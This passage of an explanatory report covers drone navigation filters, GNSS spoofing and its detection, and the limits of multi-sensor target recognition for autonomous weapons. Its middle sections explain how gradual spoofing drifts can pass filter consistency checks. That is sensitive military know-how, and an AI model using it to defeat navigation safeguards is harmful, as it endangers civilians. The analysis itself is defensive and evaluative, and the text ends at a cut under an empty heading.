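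Suppose a drone is flying along a straight route. Its last estimate put it 400 metres from the start, with a σ of 30 metres. Odometry then measures 600 metres of movement, with a σ of 40 metres. To predict the new position, the filter adds the movement to the old estimate and adds the variances:

x′ = x + d = 400 + 600 = 1,000 m

P′ = P + Q = 30² + 40² = 2,500 m², so σ = 50 m

Here x is the old estimate, d the measured movement, P the variance of the old estimate and Q the variance that the movement adds. The prime marks a prediction.

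A terrain match now gives a position fix *z* of 1,060 metres with a σ of 20 metres, or a variance R of 400. The filter compares the fix with the prediction. Engineers call the difference the innovation:

y = z − x′ = 1,060 − 1,000 = 60 m

Next the filter calculates a weight, the Kalman gain, from the two variances:

K = P′ / (P′ + R) = 2,500 / 2,900 = 0.86

The weight always lies between 0 and 1. It is high here because the prediction is much less certain than the fix. In the last step, the filter moves the estimate 86 percent of the way to the fix and reduces the variance:

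x = x′ + K·y = 1,000 + 0.86 × 60 ≈ 1,052 m

P = (1 − K)·P′ ≈ 345 m², so σ ≈ 19 m

The combined estimate is slightly more precise than the fix alone and much more precise than the prediction. If the drone then flies another 600 metres without a new fix and with the same odometry error, σ rises to 44 metres. After a further 600 metres, it reaches 60 metres.

The new σ depends only on the two variances, not on the fix's value. If the terrain match had given 1,200 metres, the filter would have moved its estimate to 1,172 metres and still reported a σ of 19. A small σ on an operator's screen is therefore no evidence that the last fix was correct.

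Engineers also partly choose the variance of the fix. They usually base it on tests, but conditions may be worse during a mission. If the terrain were so featureless that the real σ of the fix was 100 metres, the correct weight would be 0.2 and the estimate 1,012 metres. A reviewer should ask where the σ values come from and whether the software raises them when conditions worsen.

### Nonlinear filters and factor graphs

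Real filters track many quantities together, and a measurement of one also corrects the others. *Dual Quaternion-Based Unscented Kalman Filter with Visual Inertial Odometry for Navigation* (Khalifa and Hashim, 2026) describes a filter that tracks 15 quantities: position, orientation, velocity, accelerometer bias and gyroscope bias, each along three axes. The inertial sensors deliver 200 readings a second and the camera only 20 images, so the filter predicts most of the time and corrects its estimates when an image arrives.

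The simple formulas assume that doubling an error doubles its effect, which isn't true of heading errors. The worst compass error in the SPRIN-D flights, 30 degrees, would leave a drone 500 metres to the side and 134 metres short after a kilometre. The extended Kalman filter, a version common in navigation, replaces curved relationships with straight lines, so it accounts for the sideways error but misses the shortfall. An unscented Kalman filter runs a small set of sample values through the full equations and uses the average and spread of the results.

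Khalifa and Hashim tested their unscented filter on recordings of a small drone flying indoors and deliberately gave it a starting position 3.46 metres from the true one. Its typical position errors on three flights were 1.03, 0.28 and 0.26 metres, compared with 2.02, 0.33 and 0.43 for an extended filter. A simpler unscented filter did slightly better on the second flight. The advantage was clearest when the filters had to recover from a bad starting estimate, which matters for a platform that launches without knowing its position accurately. Indoor flights are weak evidence of how the filter would perform over a route of hundreds of kilometres.

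A Kalman filter usually keeps only its latest estimate. A factor graph keeps a series of past positions and the measurements that connect them, and the software searches for the path that best fits all the measurements. When a new position fix arrives, the software can revise its estimate of where the platform was a minute ago and reinterpret the measurements from that moment.

*Real-time tightly coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (Cioacă, Irofti and colleagues, 2026) tests a factor graph on data from a vehicle that drove the same loop twice in Hong Kong, where buildings block and reflect satellite signals. Satellite-only software produced a valid position only about 40 percent of the time. The factor graph combined inertial readings with the measured distance to each satellite, so it could use signals from only two or three satellites, whereas a receiver alone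 needs four. Its horizontal error was within 10 metres about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for satellite positions alone.

Height was less reliable. On the second loop, the factor graph's three-dimensional error was 23 metres, compared with 12 metres for satellite positions alone at the same moments. Cioacă and colleagues excluded a short stretch between very dense buildings where every method did badly. The data contain weak and reflected signals but no deliberately false ones, so the results cover the factor graph's benefit under poor reception but don't test it under attack.

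### How fusion becomes overconfident

Cioacă and colleagues build their factor graph on what they call the common assumption of independent errors, and the Kalman filter formulas above also depend on it. Errors with unrelated causes partly cancel when measurements are combined, whereas errors with the same cause reinforce each other. A filter that treats errors as independent still reduces its estimated uncertainty when they share a cause.

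Suppose two fixes each have a σ of 20 metres and the filter averages them. The variance of the average is

σ²(1 + r) / 2

where *r* is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 400 × 1.8 / 2 = 360, and the true σ is 19 metres. A filter that assumes independence calculates 400 / 2 = 200 and reports 14 metres. The second fix has barely improved the position, but the reported uncertainty has fallen by almost a third.

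More fixes of the same kind make the gap wider:

| Number of fixes averaged | σ if the errors were independent (m) | True σ with correlation 0.8 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 | 6 | 18 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 |

With ten fixes, the filter calculates a 95 percent chance that the true position is within about 12 metres either side of its estimate, but the real chance is about 50 percent.

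An outdated or misplaced map can cause errors in several navigation methods at once. Terrain matching uses a radar altimeter and image matching uses a camera, but both fixes will be wrong in the same direction if engineers aligned both maps to the same faulty survey. In *Cross-Session 3D LiDAR and Camera Fusion for Robust Localization*, Quach, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a model of a building's surroundings from 60 smartphone photographs, then corrected a drone's lidar odometry by matching its camera images to that model. Many flights can use the same model. If it were 5 metres out of place, every drone that used it would have the same error, so agreement between the drones would not show that their positions were correct.

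Otherwise unrelated navigation methods can have correlated errors if they share a clock. An onboard clock that has run slow shifts a position calculated from the stars and can also distort measured distances to radio transmitters. Similarly, a change in air pressure due to weather causes the same height error in every method that uses the pressure sensor. Errors can also be correlated across readings from a single sensor, so averaging a hundred readings from an accelerometer with a constant bias does not reduce the bias.

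To limit the problem, designers can have the filter estimate the shared error, such as a map offset, if another sensor can reveal it. They can also enter larger σ values than the tests gave, or use covariance intersection, which avoids understating the combined uncertainty even when the correlation is unknown. For the two fixes above, covariance intersection would give a σ of 20 metres, close to the true 19. If the errors were independent, it would overstate the uncertainty, because the true σ would be 14 metres.

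### Testing whether a reading fits

Most filters check a reading before using it. They square the disagreement between the reading and the prediction, and divide by the variance they expect that disagreement to have:

score = y² / (P′ + R)

If the filter's σ values are right, genuine readings score 1 on average, and only 5 percent of them score above 3.84. A filter with that threshold discards any reading that scores higher.

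| Disagreement (m) | σ of prediction (m) | σ of fix (m) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 20 | 1.24 | Accept |
| 200 | 50 | 20 | 13.8 | Reject |
| 200 | 150 | 20 | 1.75 | Accept |
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 7.2 | Reject |

The top two rows use the prediction from the worked example. A fix 60 metres from the prediction is unremarkable, but one 200 metres away is very unlikely to be genuine, so the filter rejects it and keeps its prediction of 1,000 metres and its σ of 50.

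In the third row, the platform has gone longer without a fix and its σ has grown to 150 metres, so the same disagreement of 200 metres now passes. This is correct, since a platform that has drifted needs large corrections, but it also means that the test accepts the largest false readings just after an outage. A reviewer should ask how the software treats the first satellite position it receives after jamming.

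The bottom row shows the effect of overconfidence. If correlated errors have led the filter to report a σ of 10 metres when the true value is 50, it will reject an accurate fix 60 metres from its predicted position. It may then keep rejecting accurate fixes and continue to navigate from a wrong position. The score shows that the prediction and the reading conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

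The threshold is a compromise between discarding valid fixes and accepting false ones. At 3.84, a drone that takes one fix a minute for five hours will discard about 15 of 300 valid fixes. Raising the threshold to 6.63 cuts that to about 3, but in the worked example it also raises the largest disagreement that passes from 105 to 139 metres. Rejection can also leave too few readings to navigate by. In the Hong Kong data, tests of this kind were the main reason the satellite-only software so often gave no position.

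Missed outliers can do more harm. Michalczyk ran a Kalman filter and a factor graph on radar and inertial data from recorded drone flights, and on one flight both failed to reject a run of bad measurements. The Kalman filter's height estimate drifted badly. The factor graph's heading estimate was so wrong that the two horizontal axes looked swapped, and it never recovered. Keeping more history did not protect it, because that history included the bad measurements.

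### Why gradual deception can pass

The consistency test compares each reading with a prediction based on earlier readings. If a false satellite signal starts by indicating a position close to the true one and then drifts away slowly, each reading differs only slightly from the prediction. The filter accepts the reading, shifts its position estimate and bases the next prediction on the shifted estimate, so the total error can grow while each reading still passes the test.

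Inertial sensors don't necessarily expose a false satellite signal that drifts slowly. The filter normally uses satellite positions to estimate the sensors' biases, so it may mistake the drift for sensor error and adjust its bias estimates to match. The corrected inertial readings then agree with the false signal.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, including Todd Humphreys, demonstrated in June 2012 that spoofing could take over a drone's navigation in flight. At the White Sands range in New Mexico, they sent a small, hovering civilian helicopter drone false GPS signals indicating that it was climbing. The autopilot made the drone descend to compensate, and a safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground. The team published its analysis in 2014.

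The experiment showed that the danger was practical, but conditions favoured the spoofer. The drone used open civilian signals, and the team worked at short range with a cooperative target. The experiment does not show how easily anyone could do the same to a fast military aircraft with an encrypted receiver and other sources of position data.

### Checks that a spoofer cannot control

Some checks examine the signal itself. Genuine satellite signals arrive from many directions, while those from a single ground transmitter arrive from one, and an antenna with several elements can detect the difference. Encrypted military signals and authenticated civilian ones are much harder to forge. But an adversary may be able to record genuine signals and retransmit them with a delay, so other checks are still needed. A sudden jump in satellite time relative to a good onboard clock is another warning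 sign.

Other checks compare the satellite position with a different kind of measurement. Odometry is useful against sudden jumps but weak against gradual shifts, because it drifts too. For an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second, a drift of 0.5 percent of the distance travelled adds 15 centimetres of error every second, which could mask a false movement of 5 centimetres per second. After an hour, however, the false movement adds up to 180 metres, which a terrain fix with a standard deviation of 20 metres would reveal. Position fixes from terrain or stars are therefore the better defence against slow deception, where the surroundings and the weather allow them.

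The estimate used to check satellite readings must also be independent of them. One solution is to run a second estimate that never uses satellite signals, even to correct sensor biases, and compare it with the main one. The second estimate will be less accurate, but spoofed satellite signals cannot shift it.

When a system has only two sources and they disagree, it can't tell from the disagreement which one is false. A third source can settle the question if its errors have a different origin. If two of the three use the same outdated map, they may agree on a wrong position and cause the system to reject a genuine satellite signal. A reviewer should therefore ask what could make each pair of sources fail together, since the number of sensors alone is a poor guide to reliability.

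### Detection rates and false alarms

Recent detection results look good apart from their false alarm rates. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) reports simulations, using the ArduPilot autopilot software, of an attack that slowly shifts the reported positions of a whole group of drones by the same amount. Because the distances between the drones stay the same, comparing their positions does not reveal the attack. The detector instead smooths each drone's innovations (the differences between predicted and measured values) over time and raises an alarm when they pass a threshold. Smoothing helps because small differences add up if they persist.

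It caught the attack in all 20 runs at each of four speeds, from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. In ten further runs per speed, it caught all ten at 1 centimetre per second but only one each at 0.5 and 0.25. In an hour, those slowest drifts would move a position by 18 and 9 metres, which could be enough to put a weapon on the wrong building.

The researchers set the innovation detector's threshold to produce false alarms in 5 percent of clean runs, and it raised one false alarm in 10 clean runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The detector's alarm rate was also one in ten against the two slowest attacks, so there is no evidence that it detected them. A detector tied to an absolute position reference caught the attack at every speed in the finer series. It could also help recover the true positions, while the innovation detector only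 raises an alarm.

Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions, an adversary spoofs 10 of them, and a detector catches every attack with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The detector raises 10 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about one alarm in six is genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, about one in eleven would be. If the adversary spoofed half of all missions, about 95 percent of alarms would be genuine at the 5 percent rate. A reviewer therefore needs to know the expected frequency of spoofing as well as the detection rate. Operators who see mostly false alarms may also start to ignore the detector.

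Research on phones has run into the same problem. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes one study that compared satellite and inertial estimates of acceleration, turning rate and orientation. The method produced few false alarms, but the researchers never tested it against spoofed signals, and they expected each phone model to need its own threshold. In another method, engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and derive the threshold from it, but its developers acknowledged that keeping the rate low was difficult. A low false-alarm rate means little without a detection rate from the same equipment, because a detector that never raises an alarm also has a false-alarm rate of zero.

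### Diverted military drones

The best-known claim that an adversary steered a military drone to a chosen place concerns the RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone that Iranian forces captured near Kashmar in December 2011. Iran announced the capture, and President Obama later acknowledged that the aircraft was American and asked for its return, but how Iran got it is contested.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* cites an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists cut its communications links, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if at its home base. In the same newspaper's *Did Iran hijack the beast*, US experts considered the technical hurdles major but not impossible to overcome, though some strongly doubted that Iran could do so.

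American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors. This weakens the spoofing claim but doesn't refute it, because a false GPS signal could still have led the aircraft astray if the inertial system took corrections from GPS and the signal passed the filter's checks. Spoofing could not have done so without those corrections, and public accounts don't establish whether the aircraft used them. David Deptula, a retired American general, attributed the landing to a problem with the aircraft. The drone's condition is also disputed. It looked largely intact in Iranian footage, but some US officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it for display.

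The Finnish investigation of 2026 is better documented, but according to Reuters it found jamming and bad weather, not a false signal. Elsewhere around the Baltic, the claims go further than the published evidence. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, blamed Russia for the 7 May strike on the Latvian fuel depot. Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia deliberately diverts drones, but it comes from the government whose drones hit the depot.

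Twelve days later, a Romanian fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. According to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026), the Estonian military said that Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS at the time. That supports the view that false signals were present but does not show that they steered this drone. Even if they did, Russia may not have intended to divert it into Estonia.

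Ordinary navigation error could explain some cases without spoofing. In March, a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, which Military Times places less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. If the port was the target and the drone had flown about 1,000 kilometres, a total error of 5 percent of that distance would be enough to explain the miss.

The drone's navigation record could help separate these explanations by showing whether satellite positions went missing, as under jamming, or continued but stopped matching the other sensors, as under spoofing. A reviewer can require a platform to store the readings its filter rejected as well as those it used, although a record on board may not survive an explosion. The head of Estonia's security service initially identified the Auvere drone as Ukrainian. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate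 attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing the drone's origin, because the explosion had left too little of it to examine.

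## Identifying objects from several sensors

An autonomous platform also combines sensors to work out what is around it. If its software labels a bus as a military truck, the label is wrong, whereas a position estimate can be 20 metres off and still be useful. Some labels depend on navigation because the platform uses its position to look up objects on a map.

### From detection to classification

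Recognition takes several steps. Detection finds something in the sensor data that might be an object of interest, such as a warm patch in a field. Classification identifies what the object is, for example a car or a particular type of tank. Tracking follows it over time, so that the software treats a truck leaving a tunnel as the same truck that went in. A platform with several sensors also needs association, which determines whether a radar return and a shape in a camera image come from the same object.

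If a platform detects 90 percent of the vehicles it passes, associates 95 percent of those correctly and classifies 90 percent of those correctly, it identifies 77 percent of all the vehicles (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90), even though each step succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. A reviewer needs the final figure as well as the figures for each step.

If detection misses an object, the later steps never process it, so a person standing beside a vehicle may not appear on the operator's screen. A tracking error can move a correct label to the wrong object. If a military truck and a civilian truck pass under the same trees and the software swaps their tracks, the civilian truck gets the military label and its high confidence.

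Association errors can come from bad timing. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in sensors that observe a vehicle's surroundings, includes processing delays that produce outdated lists of targets. If cars are driving in a line at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, a radar list that is one second old shows each car where the car behind it is now. The software can then pair almost every radar return with the wrong car without detecting an error, because the positions match.

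Small objects leave less room for error. According to *LER-YOLO* (2026), a paper on detecting small drones, a shift of a few pixels can separate the visible and infrared traces of one tiny target. The software may then count one drone as two, or combine the image of one object with the heat of another.

### What each sensor adds and misses

| Sensor | What it adds | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
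| Visible-light camera | Shape, colour, texture and markings | Objects in darkness, glare, fog or camouflage |
| Infrared (thermal) camera | Heat, by day or night | Most painted markings; objects as warm as their surroundings |
| Radar | Distance, speed and, with some radars, images through cloud and darkness | Fine detail; hidden objects; any object during effective jamming |
| Radio receiver | The direction and often the type of a transmitter | Anything that is not transmitting; imitated signals |
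| Microphone | The engine sound of low-flying aircraft | Distant or quiet objects; sounds masked by noise |

Feng et al. (2026), in *InfraNet*, give the usual reason for pairing visible and thermal cameras: visible images show texture in good light, while thermal images remain useful in darkness and bad weather. However, *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports that infrared drone images differ greatly within and between datasets, which makes it hard for a detector to work reliably across all of them.

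No sensor is always the most robust. *AVID* (2026) simulated disturbances in images of tiny aerial targets and calculated an upper limit on classification error. Severe speckle noise raised this limit from 0.15 to 0.38 for visible images, but only from 0.16 to 0.22 for infrared. Under severe motion blur, the limit was about 0.22 for both. The study warns against using its averages to rank sensors in general.

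Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image from echoes collected as the radar moves, has different problems. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists speckle, objects hidden behind others, and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears displaced towards the radar. A radio receiver may recognise a military radio, but it produces no image, so it can't show who is standing next to the antenna.

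### Why most alarms can be false

Like a spoofing detector, a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are military. A classifier flags 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. It raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28 percent of its alarms are correct. The general formula is

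share of alarms that are correct = p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the proportion of vehicles that are military, d the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags and f the share of civilian vehicles that it flags.

The proportion p, or base rate, depends on the road. If engineers tested the same classifier on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, 95 percent of its alarms would be correct. Even an honest test like this can mislead a commander about how likely an alarm is to be correct on a road where most vehicles are civilian.

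A second sensor can greatly improve the result if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, meaning it wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles whether or not the first sensor flagged them. The table assumes both sensors have the same error rates.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Military vehicles flagged, of 20 | Civilian vehicles flagged, of 980 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
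| One sensor alone | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Both agree, independent errors | 18 | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| Both agree, second sensor repeats half of the first's false alarms | 18 | 24 or 25 | 42% |
| Both agree, identical errors | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent errors | 20 | 96 | 17% |

When two sensors make independent errors, requiring both to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one more military vehicle. Accepting an alarm from either sensor finds nearly every military vehicle but almost doubles the false alarms.

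Published false-alarm rates are often ambiguous. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. This could mean that 1.6 percent of its alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set it off. In the second case, 1,000 harmless sounds would cause 16 false alarms, which could outnumber the real ones on a quiet night.

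### Recognition in new places and weather

The 95 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate in the example hold only under the conditions in which they were measured. If fog or unfamiliar terrain reduced detection to 60 percent and raised the false-alarm rate to 10 percent, the classifier would raise 12 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 11 percent of its alarms would be correct.

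In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network on ATRNet-STAR, a collection of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. The network classified 91 percent of test images correctly. When he trained and tested it on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still got 63 percent right, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle.

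That shortcut fails in a new place. In a separate test, the network scored 97 percent on new images from its two training scenes and 23 percent on images from three other scenes. Showing it only the vehicle raised its score in the other scenes to 31 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images did no better in the new scenes. Shaya works alone and tested only two networks, but his result falls within the published range of 13 to 34 percent for this test.

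Accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle. It fell to 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. If a drone approaches at an unplanned height, it may see known types of vehicle from an angle not covered in training.

The most direct test on military imagery is even less encouraging. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on STORE, a non-public European military dataset. Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false reports. A perfect detector scores 100, but the score is not the percentage of objects found. The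 best detector scored 27 on aerial images. Under a stricter measure, none scored above 10 on small objects in aerial images.

These detectors had never been trained on military images, so a specialised system should do better. Extra training on civilian drone images raised one detector's score from 17.5 to 27. Some of the low scores came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which may not matter to an operator who only needs to know that a vehicle is there. Liezenga and colleagues took all their aerial images at a site in France and all their ground images at one in Norway, so they cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

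Other studies of aerial images found the same dependence on location and viewpoint. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, describe detectors that were trained on images of one region and failed in others. Adding artificial images of the new region improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent compared with training on the original region alone. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) examined detectors that look for any object a user names. The study reports a score of 0.53 on one aerial dataset and 0.12 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed objects and false reports. The detectors had learned from ground-level photographs, which show the wheels of cars, but wheels are not visible in drone images taken from directly above.

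Some kinds of bad weather reduce the accuracy of object detection more than others. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime road images and tested them in other conditions. The most accurate, YOLO11m, scored 68 in clear weather, 69 in fog, 52 in both rain and snow, and 32 at night. Claims that a system works in bad weather therefore need to specify the type of weather.

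The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so the weather may not explain all of the difference. The night images also contained only 22 trucks, of which YOLO11m found five. Results from road cameras are at best a rough guide to performance on drones, and tests with drone images are only beginning to catch up. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, notes that most recent tests of this kind were published alongside a new detector, whose developers have an interest in the result.

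### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles

An adversary can also use camouflage to make vehicles harder to identify. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. Its average precision fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones, with branches and netting reducing it the most. The vehicles were usually still clearly visible in these close-up, ground-level pictures, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

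The researchers then used image-generating software to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9 without making uncamouflaged vehicles harder to recognise. Drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The test set had only 303 camouflaged pictures, covering seven types. Stein and colleagues show that training can recover some of the lost performance, provided engineers anticipate the camouflage.

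There is much less evidence on decoys. CSIS writes that recognition software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but also calls them one of the most pressing problems for such software. Inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and operators. The claim that the software counters decoys and camouflage rests on interviews rather than a controlled test. To assess it, a reviewer would need to know how many decoys the software encountered, how many it classified as real and how many real vehicles it classified as decoys.

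Unfamiliar vehicles cause a related problem, because many classifiers must choose from a fixed list. Shaya gave his network images of most vehicle types at the angle used in the test, but withheld them for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9 percent, compared with 22 percent when the network had no images of any type at that angle. The network assigned most of the vehicles in those few types to types it had learned better. A classifier whose library has excellent images of enemy vehicles but few of local farm machinery could likewise label a tractor as the military vehicle it most resembles. Updating the library also takes time. CSIS reports that the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone or weapon.

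### When a second sensor reduces misidentification

The case for fusion is strongest when the sensors measure different things, because a decoy then has to fool both. A plywood tank may look real to a visible-light camera, but a thermal camera could show that it has no warm engine. *RTFDNet* (2026) cites several systems in which combined visible and thermal images gave better results than either alone.

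Fusion can also adapt to conditions. In *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions*, Chen, Bin and colleagues (2025) collected 13,353 pairs of visible and infrared drone images and labelled each pair with its altitude, camera angle, time, weather, light and type of scene. Their software learns how much weight to give each camera under different conditions, which they report improves detection. They also labelled the objects in each kind of image separately, 161,799 in the visible images and 162,253 in the infrared. At least 454 of the infrared objects therefore have no counterpart in the visible images, and a system that required both cameras to agree would miss them.

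The argument against fusion is that the sensors' errors may have a common cause, as with position fixes. If engineers train a radar classifier and a camera classifier at the same test site, both may learn to recognise the site. Physical differences between sensors offer less protection when an enemy is deliberately trying to defeat them. For example, an inflatable tank with a heater inside can fool both a camera and an infrared sensor. Multi-spectral camouflage is also designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

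Fusion can also make a platform depend on every sensor working. According to *RTFDNet*, current fusion systems are not robust enough when a sensor fails. Feng et al. compare merging image features from two cameras inside one neural network with running a separate detector for each camera and combining their decisions. Merging features often works better when both cameras are reliable. Separate detectors take more computing power, but they let an operator see when the cameras disagree, which a single merged answer can hide.

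The order in which a platform uses its sensors also matters. According to CSIS, operators keep many Ukrainian radars off by default so that their signals don't attract an attack, and switch them on mainly after an acoustic alert. The radar can then reject a false alarm from the microphones, but it can't find an aircraft they missed.

To judge a claim about fusion, a reviewer should ask how often the second sensor also misidentified the objects that the first got wrong. In the road example, this rate would be 5 percent if the sensors' errors were independent and 100 percent if they were identical. The developer has to test both sensors on the same objects to measure it, because it cannot be calculated from each sensor's accuracy alone.

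### Whether confidence scores are right

Classifiers usually give each label a confidence score. A classifier is calibrated if these scores match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly label about 90 percent of the objects it scores at 90 percent. If it labels only 65 percent of them correctly, it is overconfident. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks down in new conditions, and that calibration error can differ between types and sizes of object.

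Engineers commonly summarise calibration in one number. They sort detections into groups by score, measure the gap between score and success rate in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |aₘ − cₘ|

ECE is the expected calibration error, nₘ is the number of detections in group m, N is the total number of detections, aₘ is the share of detections in group m that are correct, and cₘ is their average confidence. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

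A detector can have a low average calibration error and still be seriously overconfident in its highest scores. Suppose it reports 900 objects with 5 percent confidence, and 5 percent of those reports are correct. It reports another 100 with 90 percent confidence, and 70 of those are correct. The calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, but 30 percent of the high-confidence reports are wrong, when their scores imply 10 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask for the success rate at the scores on which people or software would act.

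Calibration also doesn't measure missed objects, so calibration and accuracy need to be measured separately. In the weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.02 in clear weather and 0.01 at night, even though its average precision fell by more than half. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, kept the largest share of its accuracy in bad conditions, but its calibration error was between 0.20 and 0.28.

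Engineers can adjust a detector's confidence scores to fit new conditions, but this doesn't recover information the sensor has lost. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street images in which such an adjustment improved calibration, but the detector still located objects less accurately because of the fog. It also points out that a score threshold chosen on old data cannot guarantee the rate of missed objects in new weather.

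A change in the base rate can make a classifier poorly calibrated even when the images look the same. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles are military. A military vehicle is then nine times as likely as a civilian one to receive a score of 90 percent. On a road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the odds that a vehicle with that score is military become 9 × 20/980, or 0.18 to 1, so only about 16 percent of such vehicles would be military.

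### How a position error attaches the wrong map label

A camera may correctly detect a building without showing what people use it for, so the software looks up the building on a map. To do this, it adds the building's measured direction and distance to the platform's own estimated position. Any navigation error therefore causes an error in the building's calculated position.

Suppose a drone detects a school, and the centre of a warehouse is 40 metres east of the school's centre. If the drone's position estimate is 30 metres too far east, the building's calculated location is 30 metres from the school's centre and 10 metres from the warehouse's. The software chooses the nearest building and labels the school as a warehouse. The camera detected a building correctly, and the confidence score for that detection stays high.

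Any eastward error of more than 20 metres would have this effect. If the true standard deviation is 18 metres, the chance is about 13 percent. If the navigation filter has averaged fixes with correlated errors and reports 6 metres, the software will calculate a chance of less than 0.1 percent. A heading error adds to the problem at long range, since an error of one degree shifts the calculated position of a building 2 kilometres away by 35 metres.

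A second camera would not reveal the mistake if it relied on the same position estimate. Comparing the building's outline with the map might reveal it, unless the two buildings looked alike. Better navigation cannot correct an outdated map, such as one that still labels a building as a warehouse when families now shelter there.

### Recognising a type and judging an attack

A perfect recognition score would mean only that the software names objects correctly. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explains in its coverage of talks on autonomous weapons that the decision to attack also involves distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions.

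An object's type does not determine whether attacking it is lawful. An army ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law generally protects it. An ordinary car may be a lawful target if it is carrying ammunition to the front. A classifier may also fail to distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one who is fighting. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system described by CSIS, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, artillery and tanks. These categories describe appearance, and each can include both lawful and unlawful targets.

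If 2 of the 20 military vehicles on the road were ambulances, a flawless classifier of military vehicles would flag both. Adding a second sensor might not prevent this. A red cross painted on the roof shows up in a visible image but often not in an infrared or radar image, so a system combining infrared and radar could identify an ambulance as a military vehicle without detecting the marking that protects it.

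Judging civilian harm also means accounting for people the software may have missed. People seen from the air are often small objects, which the detectors in the STORE tests were worst at detecting. Suppose a detector finds 60 percent of people and three are standing near a target. It would miss all three about 6 percent of the time if its errors were independent, but would probably miss them all if they were under the same roof. A display that shows no people is therefore only weak evidence that none are there.

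More sensor data can help the person making the judgement. CSIS describes a thermal camera on an American Skydio drone that can indicate whether a vehicle was recently in use or has been abandoned. But a warm engine does not show who is inside or whether they are trying to surrender.

Researchers can check the label "T-72 tank" against a photograph, but not whether a force may attack a particular T-72, because that depends on what its crew is doing, who is nearby and what the attack would achieve. A reviewer should ask who supplies those facts, how old they may be when the weapon strikes, and what the system does if they are missing.

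## How machine speed shortens the decision cycle

The information behind a strike starts to go out of date as soon as a sensor records it. A shorter decision cycle leaves less time for the situation to change, so a weapon is less likely to arrive after a military truck has left or a family has come home. It also gives people less time to notice that the information was wrong. The balance between these effects depends on which stages of the cycle a force shortens.

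### Delays between sensing and acting

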